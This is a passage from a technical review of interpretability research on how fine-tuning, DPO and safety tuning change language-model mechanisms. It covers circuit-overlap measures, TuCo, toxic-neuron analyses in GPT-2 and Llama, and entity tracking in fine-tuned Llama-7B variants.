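In the example with four heads, an edge overlap of 0.33 is not enough to show that the mechanism changed. We would first extract the base circuit several times. If two six-edge extractions from the unchanged model share only four edges, their overlap is 4/8, or 0.5, and 0.33 is much weaker evidence of a change. We would then test whether the base circuit's edges still perform the task in the tuned model. If they do, the rewiring may not matter. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit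 Transfer* (2026) likewise notes that two models can work similarly without overlapping circuits.

### How much overlap unrelated tasks have

High overlap can mislead for a different reason. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether a circuit recurs across examples of one task, which they call consistency, and whether it differs from the circuits of other tasks, which they call specificity. They used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, pretrained on natural text. Some tasks were synthetic, such as two-digit addition, while others used science questions from real exams.

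For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP block mattered to the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

To find out whether a circuit matters, they set its outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and mix of component types, drawn from outside the circuit:

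```
necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit)
            / normal accuracy
```

The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. The study estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to approximate activation patching.

| Result | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
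|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own, because the circuits are largely the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Neurons, by contrast, are specific to a task but mostly change from one prompt to the next.

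At least one task, however, has a part of its own at this level. Removing the components that only the addition circuit contained reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The main results also held when Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or multi-step tasks.

A high overlap between the base and tuned circuits may not show that the task's mechanism survived fine-tuning. Suppose the two circuits have a node overlap of 0.6. That is far above the 0.05 or so expected from two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components, but only slightly above 0.56, the average overlap between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks in the same model. The 0.6 could therefore just reflect general-purpose MLP blocks that are still in use, as they would be in almost any tuned model that still works.

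Comparing neurons can lead to the opposite error. Neurons hardly recur between prompts even in an untuned model, so a near-zero overlap does not by itself show that fine-tuning created a new mechanism. The method of estimating importance also has to stay the same, since the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23. Old mechanisms may still survive fine-tuning, but overlap is evidence of this only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks.

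### Circuit distance and stability

Overlap treats an edge as either present or absent, so it ignores an edge that merely weakens. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, instead give each connection a causal effect, the amount by which the model's output changes when they patch that connection. Circuit distance adds up the changes in these effects:

```
I(e)     = | output with connection e patched − normal output |
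distance = sum over all e of | I_before(e) − I_after(e) |
```

They then divide by the largest range of effects observed, because outputs have different scales on different tasks.

A connection whose effect falls from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.8 to the distance, and so do eight connections that each change by 0.1. The total therefore can't show whether a change is localized, and we need to know how the change is spread over the connections. The distance also misses reversals, because each effect is an absolute value. If a connection raised an answer's score before fine-tuning and lowers it by the same amount afterwards, it adds nothing to the distance.

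Circuit stability measures how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. Chen and colleagues draw two random samples, each a fifth of the task's data, and rank all connections by their effect in each sample. Stability is the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order. They interpret the two measures together:

| Distance from the starting model | Stability | Interpretation by Chen and colleagues |
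|---|---|---|
| Small | High | The same components hold a settled mechanism |
| Small | Low | The same components are still revising it |
| Large | High | A settled mechanism has moved to other components |
| Large | Low | The model is revising the mechanism and moving it |

I would be cautious about the rows with low stability.

Low stability could mean that learning is unfinished, that the model solves different prompts in different ways, or that most effects are too small to rank reliably. It is therefore more useful as a warning about noise than as a sign of unfinished learning. Before interpreting a distance between two models, we should measure the distance between two samples of prompts in the base model, since any smaller distance could be sampling error.

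### Probes and patching between two models

Training a new linear probe on the fine-tuned model tests whether the information is still there, while reusing the base model's probe tests whether it is still stored in the same direction. If the new probe works and the old one fails, the information has survived in a different encoding.

Neither version shows that the model uses the information, so probes need to be paired with a causal test, usually activation patching. Makou and colleagues describe it as three runs of one model: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on a prompt without the relevant information, and a patched run that repeats one of these with a single component's activation copied from the other. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is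 sufficient to restore the answer.

Patching between two models uses the same prompt in both and copies an activation from the base model into the tuned one. With F as performance on the old task, the share of the old behaviour that returns is:

```
recovery = (F(tuned, patched) − F(tuned)) / (F(base) − F(tuned))
```

If replacing the output of a few heads gives a recovery near 1, those heads carry most of the difference between the models. A high recovery is weak evidence unless the patch is small. Copying the entire residual stream after the last block always gives a recovery of 1, because the base model has then done all the computation.

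Fine-tuning can also make a patch fail when the old mechanism is intact, if later layers now use a different encoding. A component that fine-tuning did not change can still carry the difference between the two models, because its input from earlier layers may have changed. To separate a change in a layer from a change in its input, we can give the base and tuned versions of the layer the same input.

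### TuCo

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, make this comparison at every layer. The name stands for tuning contribution, and the method needs both the base and the tuned model. For a given prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the tuned model and record the residual stream x before each layer.
2. Give x to the base model's version of that layer. Its output is the pretrained part, P.
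3. Subtract P from the tuned layer's output. The remainder is the fine-tuning part, T.
4. Add up the P vectors and the T vectors over all layers, at the last token only, and compare their sizes.

```
TuCo = ‖sum of T‖ / (‖sum of P‖ + ‖sum of T‖)
```

The size ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. TuCo lies between 0 and 1 and takes about as much compute to calculate as running a model twice.

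Nuti and colleagues use an example to show why they don't simply compare final outputs. The residual stream starts at zero, and h is any nonzero vector. The base model's first layer adds h, and its second adds a copy of whatever is in the stream. The tuned model's first layer adds 2h, and its second adds nothing. Both models end with 2h in the stream, although their layers compute different things.

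| Layer | Base model adds | Tuned model adds | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | 2h | h | h |
| 2 | h | 0 | 2h | −2h |
| Total | 2h | 2h | 3h | −h |

Both models end at 2h, so a comparison of outputs finds no difference, but TuCo is 1/(3 + 1), or 1/4.

The split is exact for every tuned model, whatever fine-tuning did to it. TuCo is therefore widely applicable, but the split is not evidence for the wrapper account. If fine-tuning deleted an old circuit completely, P would still contain that circuit's output, and T would contain the same output with a minus sign. P can also differ from what the base model added. In the example, P totals 3h while the base model added only 2h, because P comes from applying the base layers to the tuned model's stream.

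TuCo also adds up the vectors before measuring their size, so changes can cancel. If fine-tuning adds h in one layer and removes it in the next, the total is zero even though the computation in between was different.

Nuti and colleagues prove that the final states of the two models must be close if the fine-tuning part stays small relative to the pretrained part throughout. The bound contains the factor (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of layers and K limits how strongly a base layer reacts to a change in its input. With K = 1 and 32 layers, this factor is about 4 billion, so in a large model the bound supports the general idea but is too loose to use numerically.

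TuCo did pass a basic check on nine real language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It should be higher on chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than on web text. For eight of the models, a random chat scored higher than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time, and for the ninth, 63% of the time. Scaling T up or down by up to 25% also changed the models' answers to questions about political and religious views, so the fine-tuning part does affect behaviour. TuCo is thus a reasonable measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a response, but it does not measure whether an old mechanism survived or where the change is located.

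### Controls and thresholds

Chen and colleagues show why a test should include random components. They located 800 components that mattered for a task in Mistral-7B, a real language model, and fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but 800 random components, with the same mix of attention and MLP parts, did about as well as the located ones. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights rather than from finding the right components.

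A model that never had the ability is harder to obtain outside a testbed. Wang and colleagues used a randomly initialized model as the control when they tested whether circuits stay similar after changes to the prompts. The pretrained model's circuits were much more stable, but a random model is a weak control because it lacks every ability. A fairer test would be to teach an invented ability to one copy of a real model but not to another, and then fine-tune both. The drawback is that the first copy learns the ability late and from synthetic data.

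The next table matches each claim to a suitable test.

| Claim | Measure | Control or comparison | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The old ability persists | New probe, plus the base circuit run in the tuned model | Model that never had the ability; circuits of other tasks | No advantage over either |
| 2. The change is small and localized | Patching a few components between the models | Random components of the same number and type | No small set restores much, or random sets do as well |
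| 3. The change sits in later layers | The same patching, layer by layer, with both versions of each layer on the same input | Equally large patches in early layers | Early layers account for as much of the change |
| 4. The ability returns quickly | Steps of reverse fine-tuning | Model that never had the ability, at the same learning rate | As many steps as the control |
| 5. Relevance and learning rate matter | Any of the above, repeated | Low and high learning rates; useful and useless old abilities | The same result in every condition |

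The thresholds should come from the comparisons in the table, not from a round number. Suppose two extractions from the unchanged base model overlap by 0.80, and circuits for unrelated tasks overlap by 0.56. A halfway threshold would be 0.68, so a base and tuned circuit that overlap by 0.62 would fail, although 0.62 may look high on its own. The halfway point is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it in advance stops a researcher from trying several measures and reporting whichever gives the preferred answer.

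## Toxicity and safety tuning: whether the old mechanism is bypassed

The wrapper account comes from studies of supervised fine-tuning, but developers often make real models safer by training them on preference data, which might change different parts of the model. Toxic language is a convenient test because models pretrained on web text learn to produce it and software can score it.

In this case, the old ability is to continue a text with insults or obscenities. If claims 1 to 3 hold, DPO should leave this ability in place, a few components should account for the change in behaviour, and those components should be in later layers.

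Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed test in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a real language model with 24 layers and about 355 million parameters.

### How GPT-2 promotes toxic words

Every neuron in an MLP has a key vector k, which determines when the neuron activates, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream:

```
m_i        = σ(x · k_i)
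MLP output = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_4096 v_4096
```

Here x is the residual stream and m_i is the activation of neuron i. The dot product x · k_i is large when the two vectors point the same way. The function σ (GeLU) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 98,304 in all.

A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, depending on its direction. To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues therefore needed a direction for toxicity. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a vector in the same space as the value vectors, so Lee and colleagues could pick the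 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. The tokens that the top vectors promote are mostly swear words, insults and sexual terms.

They then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They prompted it with 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the subset that elicits extremely toxic text. An automated classifier, Perspective API, gave the continuations an average toxicity of 0.453. Subtracting the probe's vector from the last layer lowered this to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of a single neuron in layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. These results show that the directions affect toxicity, but they are weaker evidence about the neurons themselves, because a subtraction at the last layer does not switch a neuron off where it normally acts.

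### How DPO steers around the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as prompts for the tuning data. They generated the preferred continuation of each prompt with GPT-2, and the rejected one by using the toxicity probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. This gave 24,576 pairs, of which training used about 6,000 before the validation loss stopped improving. The continuations were therefore synthetic, but the tuning prompts, test prompts and pretraining data were natural.

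DPO reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights hardly changed. All of them, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals.

The toxic neurons could therefore still promote the same words, but they activated less. Since their key vectors had barely changed, the drop in activation had to come from changes in the residual stream that reached them.

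Lee and colleagues explain this using a neuron's activation region, the set of residual-stream vectors x for which x · k is positive, where k is the neuron's key vector. If earlier layers move the stream out of this region, the neuron stops contributing, even though the neuron itself is unchanged. The next table shows this for a neuron with key vector (1, 0), where the tuned model's earlier layers add an offset of (−1, 0).

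| | Residual stream x | x · k | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 v |
| After DPO | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 v |

On the test prompts, Lee and colleagues found a consistent shift of this kind at layer 19 and lower activation of that layer's most toxic neuron.

The offset comes from value vectors in the layers just before, most of which had moved in the opposite direction to it. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GeLU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of the change when it multiplies the value vector.

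Tiny changes to many neurons can add up to a large one. For example, suppose DPO moves the value vectors of 50,000 inactive neurons by 0.0002 each along (1, 0), and each neuron has an activation of −0.1. Together they add 50,000 × 0.0002 × (−0.1) = −1 along that axis, which is the whole offset in the table. These numbers are invented, but the 19 layers before layer 19 do contain 77,824 MLP neurons.

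This explanation is based on comparing directions. A more direct test would be to restore the original value vectors in the earlier layers and check whether the toxic neurons activate again.

Lee and colleagues also restored the model's original level of toxicity, so DPO had not removed the ability to produce toxic text. This is stronger evidence for claim 1 than the similarity of the weights, because they trained for only about 1,500 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which could hardly have moved the weights far under any objective.

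However, the old ability survives in a different sense than in the letter-counting models. Those models still computed the number of a's, but a later part of the network changed the answer. In GPT-2, the toxic neurons remain intact but mostly contribute less, so "bypassed" describes the change better than "wrapped".

### Persistence in other models and tasks

The old computation seems to keep running more fully in Pythia-1B, another real language model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) introduces a different way to reduce toxicity and includes a DPO model for comparison. It uses 426 natural prompts for which the base model predicts a toxic next token, and converts the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In both models, the probability of the toxic tokens starts to increase at around layer 10 and then rises sharply. Lee and colleagues had applied the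 same layer-by-layer analysis to GPT-2 and found that DPO made the model promote a toxic word far less.

Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) examines GPT-2 after training for positive sentiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model's behaviour. The weights changed very little, and the value vectors associated with negative sentiment stayed almost the same. The paper calls the result a wrapper but likens it to the offset that Lee and colleagues found. Under the definition used for the synthetic claims, an offset that extends across many layers isn't a wrapper.

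Components can change roles even when the weights stay similar. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) removes the output of each of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3-8B, one at a time, on 300 question-answering inputs. It measures how each removal changes the target token's score relative to a competing token's. A layer has a positive effect if it favours the target. DPO changed these effects by 1.00 score units on average, and the mean effect changed sign in 8 layers. After DPO, 11 layers still worked against the target on average. Some of the opposing computation therefore survives, although DPO considerably reorganizes what the layers do.

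These results support persistence across several models, but none includes the control that claim 1 requires. For toxicity, that control would be a model pretrained on text without toxic language.

### Why the change is not a wrapper

GPT-2 fits claim 1 reasonably well but not claim 2. Lee and colleagues found small changes in value vectors across many MLP layers, whereas removing 5 to 15 neurons had brought back letter counting. Much of the change in GPT-2 also comes before the toxic neurons, but a wrapper would come after them.

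Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern with the same preference pairs. In GPT-2 small, they compared activations before and after DPO on a sample toxic continuation. The changes were small and spread over many layers and tokens. Across toxic prompts, however, activations changed most in the neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the toxicity direction or pointed most directly away from it.

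Lee and colleagues conjecture that the spread comes from a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the base model's:

```
KL = sum over tokens of  p_tuned × log(p_tuned / p_base)
```

The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Many preference-tuning methods penalize it so that the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, which may allow large changes in a few late layers.

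In DPO the penalty is implicit. With π for the tuned model and π_ref for the frozen copy, the loss is:

```
loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(good) / π_ref(good)]
                   − β log[π(bad)  / π_ref(bad)] )
```

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from an objective with an explicit KL penalty. The constant β controls how strongly that penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model.

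The conjecture is plausible, but the KL divergence limits changes in the output probabilities and doesn't directly limit changes in the weights. A wrapper that acted only on toxic text could also keep the model's behaviour on other text close to the original. The two experiments also differed in model size, data and learning rate, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the KL term. At least one method with a KL term does concentrate its changes. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' alternative to DPO penalizes divergence on harmless text, yet mainly alters deeper layers at the toxic tokens.

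Some researchers do report localized changes from alignment. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this favoured the answers that people preferred. The effect peaked in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16. This is weak evidence for a small, localized change, for three reasons:

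- It comes from one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers.
- Copying a layer's whole hidden state also brings along what the earlier layers computed.
- A regression picked out layer 8 as the only relevant layer, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences in that layer went with smaller gains.

Even at face value, a peak in the middle would not support claim 3.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a better-known result from Wei and colleagues, who found that the region contributing to safety alignment makes up less than 3% of a model's weights. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 3% is 210 million weights, and they need not lie close together, so a sparse change can still reach every layer.

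*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests claim 3 directly by combining layers from the base and tuned models. It puts the tuned model's late layers after the base model's early layers, and compares their effect with that of the same late layers after the tuned model's own early ones. If fine-tuning adds only a late wrapper, the late layers should work about equally well after either set of early layers. The paper cautiously concludes that there is a local difference in how the late change uses the state it receives, so a late change can depend on what tuning did earlier in the network.

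### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues had shown that DPO makes toxic neurons less active, but not how much of the fall in toxicity this causes. Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured that share in four real language models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, is also an author of this one.

They again used the 24,576 synthetic pairs and the 1,199 natural test prompts. In each model they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with a toxicity probe. They then set these neurons' activations in the base model to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else.

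For GPT-2 medium, toxicity was 0.545 before DPO, 0.210 after it, and 0.465 with the patch. The patch therefore accounts for this share of DPO's effect:

```
(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 24%
```

For Llama-3.1-8B the calculation is (0.496 − 0.488) / (0.496 − 0.241), or about 3%.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
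| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

These scores come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so we can't compare them with the 0.453 and 0.208 that Lee and colleagues reported.

The result corrects part of the earlier explanation. Lee and colleagues had already described the weight changes as distributed, and that still holds, but the changes do not work mainly by keeping the residual stream away from a small set of toxic neurons. In GPT-2, 256 neurons make up only 0.26% of the total but account for 24% of the effect. At least three quarters of the effect remains unexplained in every model, and nearly all of it does in Llama and Gemma.

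Localization therefore fails twice, since neither the changed weights nor the neurons that carry the effect form a small group.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest of the effect across all MLP neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its value vector and measured how far the result pointed in the toxic direction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity than before, and the others contributed more. The fall in toxicity is the net result of these opposing changes.

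A neuron can contribute less toxicity in four ways, depending on whether its value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. In the invented example below, a neuron's contribution is its alignment times its activation, where alignment is +1 if the vector points towards toxicity and −1 if it points away.

| Group | Alignment | Activation before → after | Contribution before → after |
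|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | +1 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Toxic, negative activation | +1 | −0.1 → −0.2 | −0.1 → −0.2 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.5 → −0.6 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −1 | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

Each contribution falls by 0.1. The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues studied belong to the first group. In the last group, an anti-toxic vector with a negative activation pushes the stream towards toxicity, so moving its activation closer to zero weakens that push.

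Yang and colleagues patched the four groups into the base model together, again using average activations after DPO.

| Model | After DPO | Four groups patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.138 | 117% |

The patch reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, and less in Llama and Gemma. The larger reduction makes sense because the patch includes the neurons whose toxic contribution fell after DPO and leaves out those whose contribution rose. When Yang and colleagues patched only the second group, toxicity rose in all four models, for example from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. The smaller reduction in Llama and Gemma is harder to explain, because the average MLP activations did not reproduce DPO's full effect even with the opposing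 neurons left out. Attention layers or differences between prompts may also matter.

The groups' contributions vary by model. In GPT-2, the first and last groups in the example are enough to produce 98% of DPO's effect, but in Llama they produce only 12%. A neuron-level explanation from one real model may therefore not carry over even to another real model.

The four groups are a way of sorting the neurons and need not be four separate mechanisms. Because the value vectors barely move, a neuron can reduce toxicity only through a change in its activation, which must fall if the neuron is toxic and rise if it is anti-toxic. The four groups follow from this arithmetic. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a neuron's alignment with toxicity and its change in activation (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the changes as largely random.

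Matching DPO's reduction in toxicity also doesn't show that a patch works the same way. Yang and colleagues also tried small activation edits that used no information from the DPO models. With one setting, these edits lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though they somewhat reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text. There seem to be many ways to make a model less toxic besides the one DPO finds.

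Finally, the four groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. The division into four groups is therefore less certain than the finding that the effect involves many neurons.

### Safety tuning in a grammar-trained model and in Llama

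Unlike the toxicity studies, which start with real models and natural prompts, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) starts with a synthetic testbed and then looks for the same effects in real models. Its first author, Samyak Jain, also led the study behind the wrapper account.

Their small transformer is about the size of the letter-counting one and was also trained on grammar strings. Each input contains two task tokens, which act like verbs, and 15 to 25 text tokens, which act like the object of a request. Each task token stands for a fixed rule that replaces every text token with another, and the model must apply both rules.

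Jain, Lubana and colleagues made an input's safety depend on the combination of task token and string, just as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. They divided the grammar's symbols into two sets. Most task tokens are safe with strings from the first set and unsafe with strings from the second. Safety tuning taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which stands for a refusal, and to keep following safe instructions. The researchers compared supervised tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. All three methods worked almost perfectly on ordinary test inputs.

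To see how the tuned model tells the two kinds of input apart, they calculated the average activation of each layer for safe and for unsafe inputs. For a new input with activation a, they then computed:

```
τ = distance(a, unsafe average) − distance(a, safe average)
```

A positive τ means the input lies closer to the safe average. After safety tuning, τ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the safe and unsafe clusters more than supervised tuning did.

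They next examined the change in the weights, ΔW, mainly in the last two blocks. A weight matrix can produce outputs only in certain directions, and ΔW mostly wrote in directions that the old matrix did not use. A small example with two dimensions shows how this can separate inputs:

```
W  = | 1  0 |      ΔW = | 0  0 |
     | 0  0 |           | 0  1 |

input     W alone    W + ΔW
(3, 0)    (3, 0)     (3, 0)
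(3, 2)    (3, 0)     (3, 2)
```

If the first input is safe and the second is unsafe, the old matrix treats them exactly alike. The change marks the unsafe input and doesn't alter the output for the safe one. In the testbed, ΔW likewise had almost no effect on safe inputs and a larger effect on unsafe ones.

For the check on real models, Jain, Lubana and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

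| Finding | Grammar-trained model | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form clusters | After safety tuning, mainly in deeper layers | In the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3; not in base Llama-2 |
| The weight change writes in new directions | More than after ordinary instruction tuning | Yes, between base and chat Llama-2 |
| The change mainly affects unsafe inputs | Almost no effect on safe inputs | Activations in Llama-2 moved further on unsafe prompts, more so in deeper layers |

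The agreement is encouraging, but the Llama prompts were artificial, even though the models and their pretraining data were natural. The researchers wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them into 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. Each copied the testbed's structure by combining an operator with an operand, such as "write" with "story" or "steal" with "money". The test shows that Llama separates safe from unsafe prompts when they are short and clear-cut like these, but real requests are often longer and more ambiguous.

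The comparison also mixes several kinds of training. In the testbed, ΔW is the difference between an instruction-tuned model and the same model after safety tuning. Meta did not release a Llama-2 model with instruction tuning alone, so Jain, Lubana and colleagues subtracted the base model from the chat model. The difference therefore includes what Llama-2 learned about following instructions.

This matters most for the second row of the table. The matrices there turn a shorter vector into a longer one, so their outputs leave many directions unused. In the grammar-trained model, the old outputs fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions. A random direction would have three quarters of its squared length outside them, which gives a sine of 0.87 on the study's measure, where 1 means entirely new. For Llama-2 7B, which goes from 4,096 to 11,008 dimensions, the sine is 0.79. A high value on its own is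 therefore close to what chance predicts. In the testbed, ordinary instruction tuning served as a comparison and gave clearly lower values, but there was no equivalent for Llama.

On claim 3, both settings show larger differences in deeper layers. A late change could produce this pattern, but so could small changes that add up across many layers. On claim 1, separate clusters don't show whether the model still works out the answer it withholds, but a probe for that answer would.

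In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, mostly on template statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." Activation patching showed that the same layers and token positions mattered for recalling facts before and after post-training. For Llama, the correlation between patching effects in the base and instruction-tuned models was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. That figure is somewhat inflated because they set the lower half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the models.

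Patching a fact's activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed similar. The direction associated with refusing a request changed, and the base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect in the post-trained model.

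This is consistent with the model keeping its old knowledge and learning a partly new way to refuse. But the released instruction-tuned models had gone through several training stages, so the comparison can't show which stage changed the refusal direction.

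## Tasks the base model already performs: entity tracking, name completion and following hints

Safety tuning aims to suppress something a model can do, but most fine-tuning uses or improves the model's existing abilities. Jain and colleagues call such abilities strongly relevant, and claim 5 predicts that claims 1 and 2 should hold best for them. The tuned model should therefore keep its old mechanism, and a few components should account for any change.

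The testbeds tested this only in an easy case, because their models had almost nothing left to learn in the strongly relevant settings. A real model, by contrast, can have an ability and still get a third of the answers wrong.

### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied such an ability in Llama-7B, a real language model. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks about one of them, for example "The key is in Box F, the lamp is in Box Q, … Box F contains the". The correct next word is "key", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names the object before the box, while the question names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding a matching stretch of text and copying what followed it.

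The pretraining data was natural, but all the test prompts were generated from a template. Vicuna is Llama-7B tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat is Llama-7B tuned on synthetic arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat is tuned on the same data without LoRA. None of the three was tuned on the box-tracking task, but Goat and FLoat became clearly better at it.

To find the circuit in Llama, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. They began with the heads that affected the prediction most directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back through the model. This gave 72 attention heads in four groups. (A few heads work at more than one token and count more than once.)

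1. Five *structure readers* gather information where the list mentions the box in question. Their exact job is unclear.
2. Twenty *position detectors*, active at the box's label in the question, work out where in the list the object stands.
3. Seven *position transmitters* carry that position to the last token.
4. Forty *value fetchers* attend to the object at that position and copy it into the prediction.

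The evidence that position matters comes from patching activations between prompts. Suppose prompt A asks about the first box, and prompt B, which has different boxes and objects, asks about the third. If we patch the position heads' activations from B into A, the model tends to answer with the third object in A's list.

Prakash and colleagues next ran Llama's circuit, unchanged, in each of the tuned models. They replaced the outputs of all attention heads outside the circuit with averages and left every MLP layer running.

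| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so these particular heads clearly still do the task after fine-tuning. This supports claim 1.

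The faithfulness of 0.89 for Goat is less impressive than it looks. A circuit that had not improved at all would still score 0.66, which is 80% of Goat's accuracy. It is more informative to ask how much of the improvement the old circuit carries:

```
Goat's total gain          0.82 − 0.66 = 0.16
gain in the old circuit    0.73 − 0.66 = 0.07   (44% of the total)
remaining gain             0.82 − 0.73 = 0.09   (56% of the total)
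```

The old circuit alone therefore accounts for less than half of the gain. This estimate is rough, partly because each accuracy comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.02. More importantly, the test disables the other heads, which may send the old heads better information in the intact model. In that case, the old heads contribute more than 0.07. Some of the 0.07 could also come from the MLP layers, which all stayed on.

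### Is it the same mechanism?

Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat's circuit from scratch and found 175 heads in the same four groups. They describe this circuit as roughly a superset of Llama's.

| Group | Llama's circuit | Goat's circuit | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
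| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

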